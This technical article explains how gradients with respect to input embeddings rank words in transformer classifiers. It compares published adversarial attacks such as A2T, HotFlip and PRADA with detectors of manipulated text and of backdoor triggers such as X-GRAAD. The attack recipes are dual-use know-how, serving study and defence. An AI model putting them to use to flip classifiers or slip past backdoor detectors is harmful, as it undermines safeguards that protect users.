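# Ranking Word Importance in Transformer Text Classifiers with Input-Embedding Gradients

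## Text classifiers, embeddings and the meaning of word importance

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed list. Companies and researchers use classifiers to sort news by topic, route customer requests, filter abusive messages and separate positive reviews from negative ones. A word importance ranking orders the words of a text by how much each one matters to the classifier's output. One popular method, which takes little computation, measures how quickly the classifier's error would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. This rate of change is called a gradient, and the words with the largest gradients rank highest. It is harder to determine whether the label really depends on those words, and the answer is partly a matter of how "depends" is defined.

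### One review, from text to loss

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey, uses sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as examples. The treebank is a collection of film-review sentences with human sentiment labels. One sentence, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", is labelled negative, but the classifier in the survey's invented example misclassifies it, giving "negative" a probability of only 0.18.

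A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser keeps common words such as "but" whole and might split "unfulfilling" into "un", "fulfill" and "ing" (the exact split differs between models). The five words of the review then become seven tokens, and most classifiers add a marker at the front, which makes eight. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its input embedding. In the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, the list has 768 numbers. Embeddings make a gradient possible because anyone who has the model can change these numbers by small amounts, such as a hundredth, which can't be done to a word.

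The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in BERT's base version. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so the vector at "drama" comes to include some information about "unfulfilling" too. A small final layer then turns one vector, usually the one at the front marker, into a score for each label. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) describes this set-up for BERT and two related models.

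Suppose the scores for the review are 1.2 for positive and −0.3 for negative. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The cross-entropy loss for a label is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. For "negative" that is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7. If the classifier had given "negative" a probability of 0.95, the loss would have been 0.05. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss over many labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from whichever label someone chooses.

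### What a gradient measures

Take a toy word whose embedding has just two numbers, a and b, and suppose the loss works out as a² + 3b. At a = 2 and b = 1 the loss is 7. Raise a by 0.01 and the loss goes up by about 0.04; raise b by 0.01 and it goes up by 0.03. Per unit of movement the rates are 4 and 3, and the pair (4, 3) is the gradient at that point. (At a = 3 the first rate would be 6, so the gradient holds only for the spot where one computes it.)

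By Pythagoras, the length of the gradient is 5. A step of 0.01 in the gradient's direction therefore raises the loss by about 0.05, which is the most a step of that size can raise it. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding result for large language models in *Jacobian Scopes*. When one token's embedding moves a tiny distance, the largest shift it can cause in a chosen output quantity is about that distance times the length of the quantity's gradient with respect to the embedding.

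With eight tokens of 768 numbers each, the film review has more than six thousand such rates, and a single backward pass computes them all. The forward pass first calculates the loss and keeps its intermediate results. The backward pass then starts from the loss and goes down through the layers. At each layer, the chain rule combines the loss's response to the layer's output with that output's response to the layer's input. The result is the loss's response to the layer's input, which is the starting point for the layer below. At the bottom, this produces a gradient vector for every token. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here only the gradients at the input embeddings are needed.

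### Four meanings of "important"

The gradient measures one kind of word importance, which is how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a word's vector. People edit text by deleting or replacing words instead of slightly changing their vectors, and deletion and replacement each give their own measure of importance.

A word's deletion score is the change in the classifier's output after the word is removed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative version, the change in the log-probability of the correct label divided by its original magnitude (the loss). A positive score means that removing the word made the correct label less probable, and a negative score means that it made the label more probable. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored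 −0.90 on a recurrent network (a design older than the transformer), which means that removing it cut the loss by 90%. Dividing by the original loss makes scores very large when that loss is close to zero. "Masterpiece" averaged 104 on the paper's most accurate network and 3.3 on the simplest, and some of that gap may reflect confidence rather than reliance on the word.

The mask score is computed by replacing the word with a stand-in at the same position. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists the stand-ins that designers of attacks on classifiers have tried: a mask token, the token for unknown words, and a vector of zeros. These are neutral in theory, but a classifier trained on ordinary reviews may have had no mask tokens in its training data, so part of the measured change can come from the unfamiliar stand-in. Deletion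 has a similar problem because it can leave ungrammatical text, such as "handsome but suspense drama".

The remaining test replaces the word with a synonym taken from a thesaurus, from nearby points in an embedding space or from a language model's suggestions. The result reflects the difference between the two words more than the importance of the original. "Unfulfilling" could look unimportant if replaced with "unsatisfying" but decisive if replaced with a looser neighbour such as "undemanding".

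These measures can disagree. If a review describes a film as both "flawless" and "a masterpiece", deleting either word alone may change almost nothing, because the other is enough for the label. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives a clearer example with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In a simple recurrent network, the large gradients were all on the second clause, yet the network labelled the sentence very negative. Removing "I hate the movie", where the gradients were small, changed the label to confidently positive. This example shows that the measures can conflict, but one sentence in a small 2015 network doesn't show how often they do so in a modern transformer.

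### Why people rank words, and at what price

Which meaning of importance matters depends on the task. In a robustness test, the tester tries to flip a text's label with as few changes as possible, so a word is important if replacing it changes the output. Roth and colleagues point out that starting with the most influential words keeps the total change small. A defender examining a suspicious text may, for example, be looking for a backdoor trigger, a word that an attacker has trained the model to link to a label of the attacker's choosing. In that case, a word is important if removing it returns the label to normal.

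Other people want an explanation to show to an auditor, a developer or the person affected by a decision. They need the ranking to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model relies on. Madsen and colleagues found little consensus on how to measure faithfulness, even though a readable explanation that is wrong about the model could do real damage in the high-stakes uses they consider.

A major advantage of the gradient is that it needs only one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about three forward passes' worth. Deleting or masking each word in a text of n words takes n + 1 forward passes, including one for the original text, and synonym scores multiply n by the number of synonyms tried per word. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific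 training, gives average lengths of 26 tokens for the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 293 for full IMDB reviews. If each token is counted as a word, a deletion ranking needs 27 passes for the average Rotten Tomatoes review and 294 for the average IMDB review.

How long the 294 runs take depends on the model. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) timed several safety filters on one machine with eight graphics processors. Ettin-150, a small encoder (a transformer that turns text into vectors rather than generating text), processed up to 244.8 conversations a second. LlamaGuard-4-12B, a filter with twelve billion parameters, processed at most 1.31. At those rates, 294 runs take a little over a second on the small model and nearly four minutes on the large one. Using gradients therefore saves too little time to matter for a single review on a small encoder, but the saving is substantial with large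 models or millions of texts.

Unlike deletion and masking, gradients also require white-box access, which means having the model's weights. Anyone who can submit texts and see the probabilities can compute a deletion score.

That condition rules out some of the classifiers in use in 2026. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe four kinds: fine-tuned encoders, models that test whether a text entails a description of each label, prompted generative language models, and a new class, typed decision models, that return a probability for every option without writing text. Fine-tuned encoders are still a default for text classification in software engineering, according to Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*. In their experiment, though, the best prompted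 language model scored 0.642 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, while the better of two plain encoder set-ups scored 0.450. Synthetic training examples and a reweighted loss closed most of the gap, and the encoder answered up to a thousand times faster.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the predictors from 24 published papers with the decision model Jev. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but fine-tuning remained the most accurate option overall. In a smaller comparison with 500 training labels per task, fine-tuned encoders closed 59% of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods, and a fine-tuned open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, closed 97%. Anyone with the weights of either kind of fine-tuned model can compute gradients. Jev gives its users only probabilities,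 rounded to two decimals, so even scoring words by deleting them misses most changes much smaller than 0.01.

### From pixels to words

The method came from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a class score. In a linear model, the size of each pixel's weight gives its importance. Because a deep network is far from linear, they approximated it near the given picture with a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. They interpreted the pixels with large gradients as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique. They also used their "saliency maps" in a contest on locating objects in photographs, where they reached 46.4% error without any training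 on object positions. The winning system, which had such training, reached 29.9%.

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the idea to IMDB reviews. They computed the loss for the opposite of the predicted label and scored each word by the dot product of its gradient and its embedding. They scored whole sentences the same way and kept only the highest-scoring ones. A separate, simpler classifier then labelled 82.84% of reviews correctly from the selected fifth of their sentences, compared with 83.04% from the full text and 73.20% from a random fifth. This is decent evidence that gradients can find useful sentences, but a sentence contains many cues and the test did not check single words. Li and colleagues, in the 2015 paper with the "hate the movie" example, displayed the absolute values of all 60 numbers in each word's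 gradient as a heat map rather than combining them with a dot product, so readers had to judge by eye which word stood out.

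## From gradient to ranked words, step by step

To rank words automatically, a program has to reduce each token's gradient to a single number, then combine the numbers for the tokens that make up a word. The usual result is a gradient norm score, which is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's input embedding. Length can be defined in more than one way, and the other steps also have no single standard method, so two programs that rank words by gradient norm can put different words first even when they use the same model and sentence.

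One complete version looks like this. The target classifier is the trained model whose decision someone wants to study, attack or defend.

```
rank_words(text, target_classifier):
    tokens, pieces_of = tokenise(text)
    E      = input embeddings of the tokens
    scores = target_classifier(E)               # forward pass
    label  = the label with the highest score
    loss   = -log( softmax(scores)[label] )
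    G      = gradient of loss with respect to E # backward pass
    for each word w in the text:
        s[w] = mean of length(G[t]) over all t in pieces_of[w]
    return the words sorted by s, highest first
```

Nearly every line could be different, and in published work nearly every line is.

### Which quantity to differentiate

The pseudocode uses the loss at the predicted label. So do two detectors of manipulated text, GradMLMD from *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and the detector in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025). A detector generally has to use the predicted label because the true label of the text it checks is unknown. An attacker with labelled test examples can use the true label instead. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021)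 presents A2T, an attack that produces extra training examples to make classifiers more robust. Its formula uses the loss at the example's own label.

With only two labels, this choice can't change the order of the words. The loss then depends only on the difference between the two label scores, so the gradient at every token is a multiple of the gradient of that difference. The multiple's size is one minus the probability of the label in the loss. For the misclassified review in the previous section, with probabilities of 0.18 for "negative" and 0.82 for "positive", the gradient of the "negative" loss at every word is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, times as long as that of the "positive" loss. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores would still select different words in the two cases. With three or more labels, the order can change too, because the two losses weight the competing labels differently.

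Another option is to skip the loss and differentiate a label's score before the softmax. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use the predicted label's score in X-GRAAD, a defence against backdoor triggers. One drawback is that the softmax cancels any change that raises all the scores equally, so a word that raises the "positive" and "negative" scores by the same amount gets a long gradient without changing either probability. This probably matters little with two labels, since each training step changes the final layer's weights for the two labels by equal and opposite amounts. It can matter more in a topic classifier with four labels.

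InterpretDL, an open-source library of explanation methods, lets the user choose between "loss", "logit" (the score before the softmax) and "probability", which is the default. According to a comment in its code, the options give similar results on different scales. Loss and probability give exactly the same ranking. The loss is −ln p, so its gradient is the gradient of p divided by −p, and dividing every word's gradient by the same number does not change their order. The logit gives only roughly the same ranking, for the reason above.

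Attackers sometimes use a custom loss instead of cross-entropy. The loss in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The constant is 7 for sentence classification, so the loss reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by at least 7. This margin loss involves only the strongest competing label, while cross-entropy involves all of them. With two labels, both losses give the same word ranking.

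In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attack a different kind of model, one that ranks documents for a search engine. Their loss compares the relevance score of the document they want to promote with the scores of the other documents in the results. They lack white-box access to the target, so they train a surrogate model to imitate its rankings and compute the gradients on the surrogate. These gradients rank words by their importance to the surrogate, so the ranking helps against the target only to the extent that both models are sensitive to the same words.

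### Where in the network to take it

To build the vector that enters its first layer, BERT looks up the token's embedding and adds one vector for the token's position and another for the text segment it belongs to. It then normalises the sum by subtracting the average of the 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned rescaling.

A norm score is the same whether the gradient is measured before or after the position vector is added. Any change to the token's embedding changes the sum by the same amount, so the two gradients are identical. Gradient times input does change, because it multiplies the gradient by the vector, which includes the position after the addition. After the normalisation step, the gradient is different, and so is any score computed from it.

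Most software takes the gradient at the token's own embedding. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models, attaches a function to the word-embedding layer that stores the gradient with respect to the layer's output during the backward pass. InterpretDL looks for a layer with "word_embeddings" in its name. ferret, a library for comparing explanations of transformer models, feeds the embeddings into the model directly and differentiates with respect to them.

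Reading the gradient at the embedding layer's output, instead of from the embedding table, gives each occurrence of a repeated word its own score. In training, each row of the table receives one gradient, the sum over all the places where that token appears. If a review contains "plot" in its first and last sentences, reading from the table would give both occurrences the same score, and opposite gradients would partly cancel.

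### From a vector to a number

The L2 norm is the ordinary length used in the previous section. For a gradient of (4, 3), it is 5. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the components and gives 7. The squared L2 norm is 25.

The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance that the embedding moves. If each of the embedding's 768 numbers can instead move independently by up to 0.01, the loss rises most when every number moves in the direction that increases the loss, and the total rise is about 0.01 times the L1 norm. Neither kind of movement is much like swapping one word for another, so it's hard to call either norm the right one.

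The L1 and L2 norms can rank words differently. A gradient of (3, 0) has a norm of 3 under both, while (2, 2) has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 2.83, so only L1 ranks (2, 2) higher. In general, the L1 norm gives higher ranks to gradients spread over many dimensions than the L2 norm does. With 768 dimensions, the L1 norm can be 1 to about 28 times the L2 norm. Yoo and Qi use L1, and most of the other recipes here use L2.

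The squared L2 norm, which Wu and colleagues use, ranks single tokens in the same order as the L2 norm, but the two can rank words differently when a program averages over the pieces of a word. For example, if one word has two pieces whose gradients have norms of 3 and 1, and another has a single piece with a norm of 2.1, the second word ranks higher by average norm (2.1 against 2), but the first ranks higher by average squared norm (5 against 4.41). Squaring also widens the gaps between scores, so a token whose gradient is twice as long as another's gets four times its score.

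Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. With a gradient of (1, −1) and an embedding of (2, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. With the same gradient and an embedding of (1, 1), the score is zero, although the gradient's length hasn't changed. The meaning of the score's sign depends on whether the program differentiated a label's score or the loss at that label. If it differentiated the label's score, a positive value means that slightly lengthening the word's embedding would raise that score. If it differentiated the loss, a positive value means that the same change would make the label less probable. Sorting signed scores from high to low puts the words with the strongest negative scores at the bottom, so ranking by influence in either direction requires taking absolute values first.

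### From pieces to words

Take the sentence "The plot was unwatchable" and a toy model whose embeddings have two numbers. Suppose the tokeniser splits "unwatchable" into three sub-word tokens, and the backward pass gives these gradients:

| Token | Gradient | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.4 |
| plot | (1, −1) | 2 |
| was | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| un | (3, 0) | 3 |
| watch | (−3, 1) | 4 |
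| able | (0, 2) | 2 |

"Plot" has one piece, so it scores 2 however the program combines pieces. "Unwatchable" has three, and its score depends on which of four common rules the program uses. The mean of the L1 norms is (3 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3, the sum is 9, and the maximum is 4. The fourth rule averages the three vectors first, which gives (0, 1), and then takes the L1 norm, which is 1. "Unwatchable" therefore ranks above "plot" under the first three rules and below it under the fourth. The ranking also reverses under the fourth rule with the L2 norm, which gives 1 for "unwatchable" and 1.41 for "plot".

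The flip happens because the vectors for "un" and "watch" cancel when averaged. The loss rises when the first number of "un" goes up and when the first number of "watch" goes down, so both tokens have a strong effect, but in opposite directions. The norm of the mean would be a sensible measure if all the pieces of a word had to move in the same direction, but replacing "unwatchable" with "dull" swaps three vectors for an unrelated one. The norm of the mean also can never exceed the mean of the norms, and the two are equal for words with one piece, so using it can only lower the scores of words that the tokeniser splits. Those are mostly the rarer words, which in a film review may well include the ones that express the verdict.

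In their character-level attack, Liu and colleagues average the norms of a word's pieces. Tuck and Verma add them up, so that words with several parts "contribute proportionally". Wu and colleagues rank individual tokens and then recover the whole word around each selected token. This amounts to taking the maximum, because each word is ranked by its highest-scoring piece.

Yoo and Qi's method is harder to classify. Their formula gives the L1 norm for a single word embedding, and for models with sub-word tokens they describe "taking the average of all sub-words constituting the word". That could mean averaging the gradient vectors or averaging their norms. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), an earlier benchmark of attack methods from the same university, attaches a similar footnote to the gradient rather than to its norm, which suggests averaging the vectors.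 The code of the TextAttack toolkit averages a word's gradient vectors and then takes the L1 norm of the result, so it would put "plot" first in the example.

Yoo and colleagues ran their benchmark in TextAttack, and the A2T attack comes from the same toolkit, so the published results of both very likely use the norm of the mean. Anyone who works from the A2T formula and averages the norms instead will build a somewhat different attack. The size of the difference depends on how many words the tokeniser splits and on the angles between the gradients of their pieces.

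The sum has the opposite bias, because an extra piece can only add to it. Liu and colleagues give the example of "boston", a single token that splits into three ("bo", "sf" and "on") when a typo turns it into "bosfon". If each piece had a gradient as long as the original token's, the split alone would triple the word's score. That may help a detector looking for misspelled words, but in an explanation of an ordinary review, it exaggerates the importance of long and unusual words.

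Averaging the norms avoids this, but it lowers the score of a word in which only one piece has a large gradient. Norms of 6, 0 and 0 average to 2, the same score as "plot", while their maximum is 6. Of the four rules, the maximum and the mean of the norms seem the easiest to defend for comparing split and unsplit words. The choice between them depends on whether one sensitive piece should be enough to give the whole word a high score.

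Two of the recent defences avoid the problem. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives each word one embedding, so an implementation for a model with sub-word tokens needs a rule for words split into several tokens. Das and colleagues score tokens without combining them into words, which suits the triggers in their experiments because these were short, rare strings such as "cf" and "mn".

### Markers, punctuation and stop words

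The markers at the start and end of the text also have gradients, but neither is a word that anyone could replace. TextAttack computes gradients for the markers and for the padding that fills up short texts, then matches each word to its own tokens, which leaves out the markers and padding. ferret removes the padding but returns a score for every remaining token, including the markers, so a user who wants the top five words has to delete the markers first.

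When a method compares each token with the average of its text, the markers change that average and could also be scored as the most suspicious token. The problem is worse for a method like X-GRAAD, which uses attention, because BERT models often direct a large share of their attention to the end marker.

Punctuation marks are tokens too, so a program that splits text at spaces will treat "unwatchable." as one word with four pieces, including the full stop. The full stop adds to the word's score under the sum, but probably lowers it under the mean of the norms if the full stop's gradient is short.

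Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "was". TextAttack's version of the A2T attack doesn't change them, which is reasonable for an attack that replaces words with synonyms, since "the" has none. Skipping stop words makes less sense when ranking words to explain a prediction, because widely used stop-word lists include "not" and "no", which can decide the sentiment of a sentence.

### Comparing scores across texts

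Using the mean of the norms, the four words of the example have scores of 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 6. A program might divide them by their sum, by the largest score or by their average of 1.5:

| Word | Score | Divided by sum | Divided by maximum | Divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unwatchable | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| plot | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| was | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
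| the | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The words are in the same order in every column, so normalisation has no effect on a method that takes the top two words or the top half. It matters only when a method uses a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 selects "unwatchable" and "plot" under the first two kinds of normalisation, and also selects "was" under division by the mean.

With the same gradients and threshold, the rule for combining pieces also changes which words are selected. If the program divides by the sum but uses the norm of the mean vector, the total is 4 and only "plot" passes the threshold, with a score of 0.50 against 0.25 for "unwatchable". If it adds the norms of the pieces, the total is 12 and only "unwatchable" passes, with 0.75 against 0.17 for "plot".

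Dividing by the sum also makes the effect of a fixed threshold depend on the length of the text. Suppose we score words by the mean of the norms again, and the review continues with weak words that score 0.5 each while the original four scores stay the same. With four extra words, the total rises from 6 to 8. The share of "unwatchable" falls to 0.375 and that of "plot" to 0.25, so only "unwatchable" passes the threshold of 0.3. With sixteen extra words, the total is 14, the two shares fall to 0.21 and 0.14, and no word passes.

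This happens because the shares always add up to 1. In a text of n words the average share is 1/n, and no more than 1/0.3 words, which means three at most, can ever reach 0.3. A lower threshold only moves the problem. At 0.05, a word in a 26-word review passes if its score is 1.3 times the average. In a 293-word review, its score has to be nearly 15 times the average. (If the added text brings strong words of its own, the number selected can rise for a while, but it can never exceed 20.)

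Dividing by the mean removes this particular effect. A threshold of 1.2 selects "unwatchable" and "plot" at all three lengths. However, the extra weak words lower the mean from 1.5 to 0.7, so the score of "unwatchable" rises from 2 to 4.3 although nothing about the word has changed. Unusually high scores are therefore easier to detect in long texts.

Another weakness of dividing by the maximum is that the top word always gets exactly 1. Every threshold up to 1 therefore selects at least one word, even in a text where all the gradients are tiny, so the method can't be used to decide whether a text contains anything suspicious. All three methods discard the overall size of the gradients, so a text with scores of 0.003, 0.002, 0.0006 and 0.0004 would produce the same table.

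### How many words to select

An attack often doesn't need to choose the number of words in advance. The greedy attacks that Yoo and colleagues tested replace words in ranked order until the label changes or no words are left. Liu and colleagues start their sentence-classification attack with the top two words and add more, up to 15, until the margin loss has fallen far enough.

GPS selects the 20 top-ranked words. Tuck and Verma tried values from 5 to 50 and found that accuracy hardly changed. Twenty words are about 7% of the average IMDB review (counting each token as a word), but in a text of 20 words or fewer, GPS selects every word. GPS masks each selected word in turn and measures how far the model's representation of the text moves. It then passes the size of that shift and the word's gradient score to the detector, a small neural network, with zeros for the words it did not select.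 GPS does not normalise the gradient scores, so anything that scales all the gradients of a text, such as the classifier's confidence, changes the detector's input.

PRADA also uses a fixed number, but of tokens, several of which may belong to the same word. Wu and colleagues take the top 50 tokens for documents that average 1,129 words and the top 20 for passages that average 58. If each token were a separate word, these would make up about 4% of a document and about a third of a passage.

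GradMLMD sorts the words by score and skips the lowest-scoring 70%, rounded down. It masks each remaining word in turn, has a language model propose three replacements, and checks whether each one changes the classifier's label. In a 293-word review, it would skip 205 words and test 88, which takes 264 classifier runs instead of the 879 needed to test every word.

The figure of 70% comes from an experiment that did not use gradients. Zhang and colleagues first ran the full procedure on every word and counted a word as dispensable if no more than one of its three replacements changed the label. In texts produced by TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, against a BERT model that sorts news by topic, 70% of the words met this condition. The share was at least as high for the other combinations of dataset and attack they tried. This is decent evidence that a detector of this kind can skip most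 words, but it doesn't show whether the gradient picks the right ones to skip. A practical advantage of using a fixed share is that small disagreements about order often don't matter. In the four-word example, GradMLMD's rule keeps "plot" and "unwatchable" under all four ways of combining pieces.

A top-k rule or a fixed share always selects some words, even in an ordinary text. GradMLMD can tolerate this because it uses the gradient only to choose which words to replace. It then judges whether the text is suspicious by the share of replacements that change the label. In GPS the gradient scores do affect the decision, but a network trained on ordinary and manipulated texts combines them with the effects of masking. X-GRAAD has no such trained detector. It classifies a text by a single score built from gradients and attention, so it needs a threshold for that score.

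Das and colleagues compute the L2 norm of each token's gradient and divide it by the average norm for the text. They then measure how much attention each token receives. In a transformer, each token's attention weights over the text sum to 1. They average these weights over all layers and attention heads, add up the weights each token receives, including from itself, and subtract the average total for the text. They multiply the gradient and attention values to get each token's score, and the highest token score is the text's anomaly score.

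The average in the attention part is always 1, because n tokens each distribute 1 unit of attention among the same n tokens. The attention part is therefore the attention received minus 1. A token with twice the average gradient that receives 1.8 units scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. With the same gradient and 0.7 units, it scores 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, which is lower than the 0 scored by a token with no gradient. A large gradient makes a token look suspicious only if the token also receives more than average attention. A trigger with a huge gradient but slightly less attention than average would rank at the bottom of the list.

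The defender sets the threshold at a percentile of the anomaly scores of clean texts in a validation set. Das and colleagues use the 95th percentile for BERT and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, but the 65th for ALBERT, another compact relative. If future clean texts resemble the validation set, about 5% of them will exceed the first threshold and about 35% will exceed the second, and the defence will alter characters in their most suspicious tokens too. In a text of n tokens, the gradient part of the score can't exceed n and the attention part can't exceed n − 1, so the highest possible score grows roughly with the square of the length. A threshold computed on short film reviews may therefore not suit long ones.

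### Six published recipes

| Recipe | Quantity differentiated | Norm | Pieces to word | Normalisation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (Yoo and Qi) | loss at the example's label | L1 | sub-word average (norm of the mean vector in TextAttack) | none | ranked order until the label changes |
| Character-level attack (Liu and colleagues) | margin loss | L2 | mean of norms | none | top 2 to 15 words |
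| PRADA (Wu and colleagues) | ranking loss of a surrogate | squared L2 | highest-scoring piece | none | top 50 or 20 tokens |
| GradMLMD (Zhang and colleagues) | loss at the predicted label | L2 | formula has one embedding per word | none | lowest 70% skipped |
| GPS (Tuck and Verma) | loss at the predicted label | L2 | sum of norms | none | top 20 words |
| X-GRAAD (Das and colleagues) | predicted label's score | L2 | none, scores single tokens | text's mean, then times attention | text's highest score against a percentile of clean texts |

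No two rows are the same, so it is risky to assume that one paper's result about "gradient ranking" holds for another paper's method. For the gradients in the example, GPS would give "unwatchable" a score of 8.2, nearly six times that of "plot", while TextAttack would give it half the score of "plot".

### What the software does by default

Some choices appear only in the code. Many networks use dropout during training, which sets a random selection of their internal numbers to zero so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Dropout is normally off when the finished model makes predictions, but TextAttack puts the model into training mode before it computes a gradient, which turns dropout back on. It runs the model twice, once to find the predicted label and once to compute the loss, with a new random selection each time, and then does the backward pass.

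As a result, two calls on the same text can return different rankings if the model has dropout. When the two most probable labels have similar probabilities, the label in the loss may also differ from the one the classifier would normally predict. A transformer doesn't need training mode for a backward pass, so the simplest remedy is to switch dropout off, as InterpretDL does before it computes anything. Averaging the gradients of several calls would also reduce the noise, but it would lose some of the speed that makes gradients attractive. TextAttack's method already takes about as much computation as four forward passes, instead of three, because of the extra run.

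If a word has no matching tokens, TextAttack gives it a score of zero. This can happen in a long text, because the tokeniser cuts the text off at the model's maximum length. Zero is a reasonable score for a word that never reaches the classifier. TextAttack's more recent "truncate_words_to" option restricts the ranking to the first N words of a text, to limit computation on very long inputs. An attack with this option can't change a decisive word after the first N, even if that word is within the model's maximum length.

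By default, ferret's "Gradient" class computes gradient times input rather than the plain gradient, using a label's score before the softmax. Unless the user specifies a label, it explains label number 1 in the model's list, whatever the model predicted. In a two-label sentiment model, that label is usually "positive", so if the model classifies a review as negative, the highest-scoring words are those that count against its decision. When set to use plain gradients, ferret adds up the absolute values of each token's gradient. This gives an L1 norm, as in TextAttack, but ferret leaves the pieces of a word separate. In the example, it would list "watch" first with a score of 4, then "un" with 3, and "able" tied with "plot".

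## What a gradient can say about removing or replacing a word

A gradient describes how the loss changes very close to the original text. Deleting or replacing a word moves the input much further, so every gradient ranking assumes the loss keeps changing at about the same rate over the whole distance. A ranking by norm also assumes the direction of the move doesn't matter. Both assumptions can fail, and fairly simple mathematics shows when.

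### The first-order estimate

Suppose an edit changes one token's embedding from e to e + d and leaves the rest of the text alone. If g is the gradient of the loss L at e, Taylor's theorem gives the change in the loss:

L(e + d) − L(e) = g · d + ½ d · Hd

The term g · d is the first-order estimate, which is like gradient times input but with the change d in place of the embedding. The other term is the curvature term, in which H is a table of second derivatives. These measure how fast each number in the gradient changes as the embedding moves. The equation is exact if H is evaluated at a particular point between e and e + d, but the theorem doesn't give its location.

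The toy loss from the first section, a² + 3b, has the gradient (4, 3) at a = 2 and b = 1. If the embedding moves by (−0.02, −0.01), the estimated change in loss is −0.11 and the true change is −0.1096. If it moves to (0, 0), the estimate is −8 − 3 = −11 and the true change is −7, because the estimate omits the curvature term, which is +4. The estimate still has the right sign, but its magnitude is more than 50% too large.

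The curvature term grows with the square of the distance the token's vector moves. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* that when the vector is set to zero, the error in the gradient estimate is at most half the largest curvature along the path times the vector's squared length. Nobody knows that largest curvature for a real model, so the bound explains why the estimate can fail, but we can't use it to work out how often it does.

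### Zeroing, masking and replacing a word

The same gradient gives a different estimate for each edit. Take the gradient (1, −1) and the embedding (2, 1) from the previous section, and suppose that the mask token's embedding is (1, 2) and another word's is (3, 0):

| New vector | Change d | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| zero vector (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | −1 |
| mask token (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | −2 |
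| another word (3, 0) | (1, −1) | +2 |

For the zero vector, d is −e, so the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Gradient times input therefore estimates how much the loss would fall if the word's embedding became zero. It doesn't estimate the effect of masking or replacing the word. Here, both of those effects are twice as large, and the effect of replacement is in the opposite direction. The gradient norm is 1.41 in all three rows.

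*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the estimate for replacements to attack a news classifier that reads text character by character. Each character is represented as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where that character's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing character a with character b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a.

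HotFlip's method also works for tokens. Looking up an embedding multiplies a one-hot vector by the embedding table, so HotFlip's estimate equals the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding (new minus old). *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this form to find word swaps that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy of the model.

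A text of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,500 allow about 975,000 single swaps, and testing them directly would take one forward pass per swap. HotFlip needs only one forward and one backward pass, followed by dot products that take little compute.

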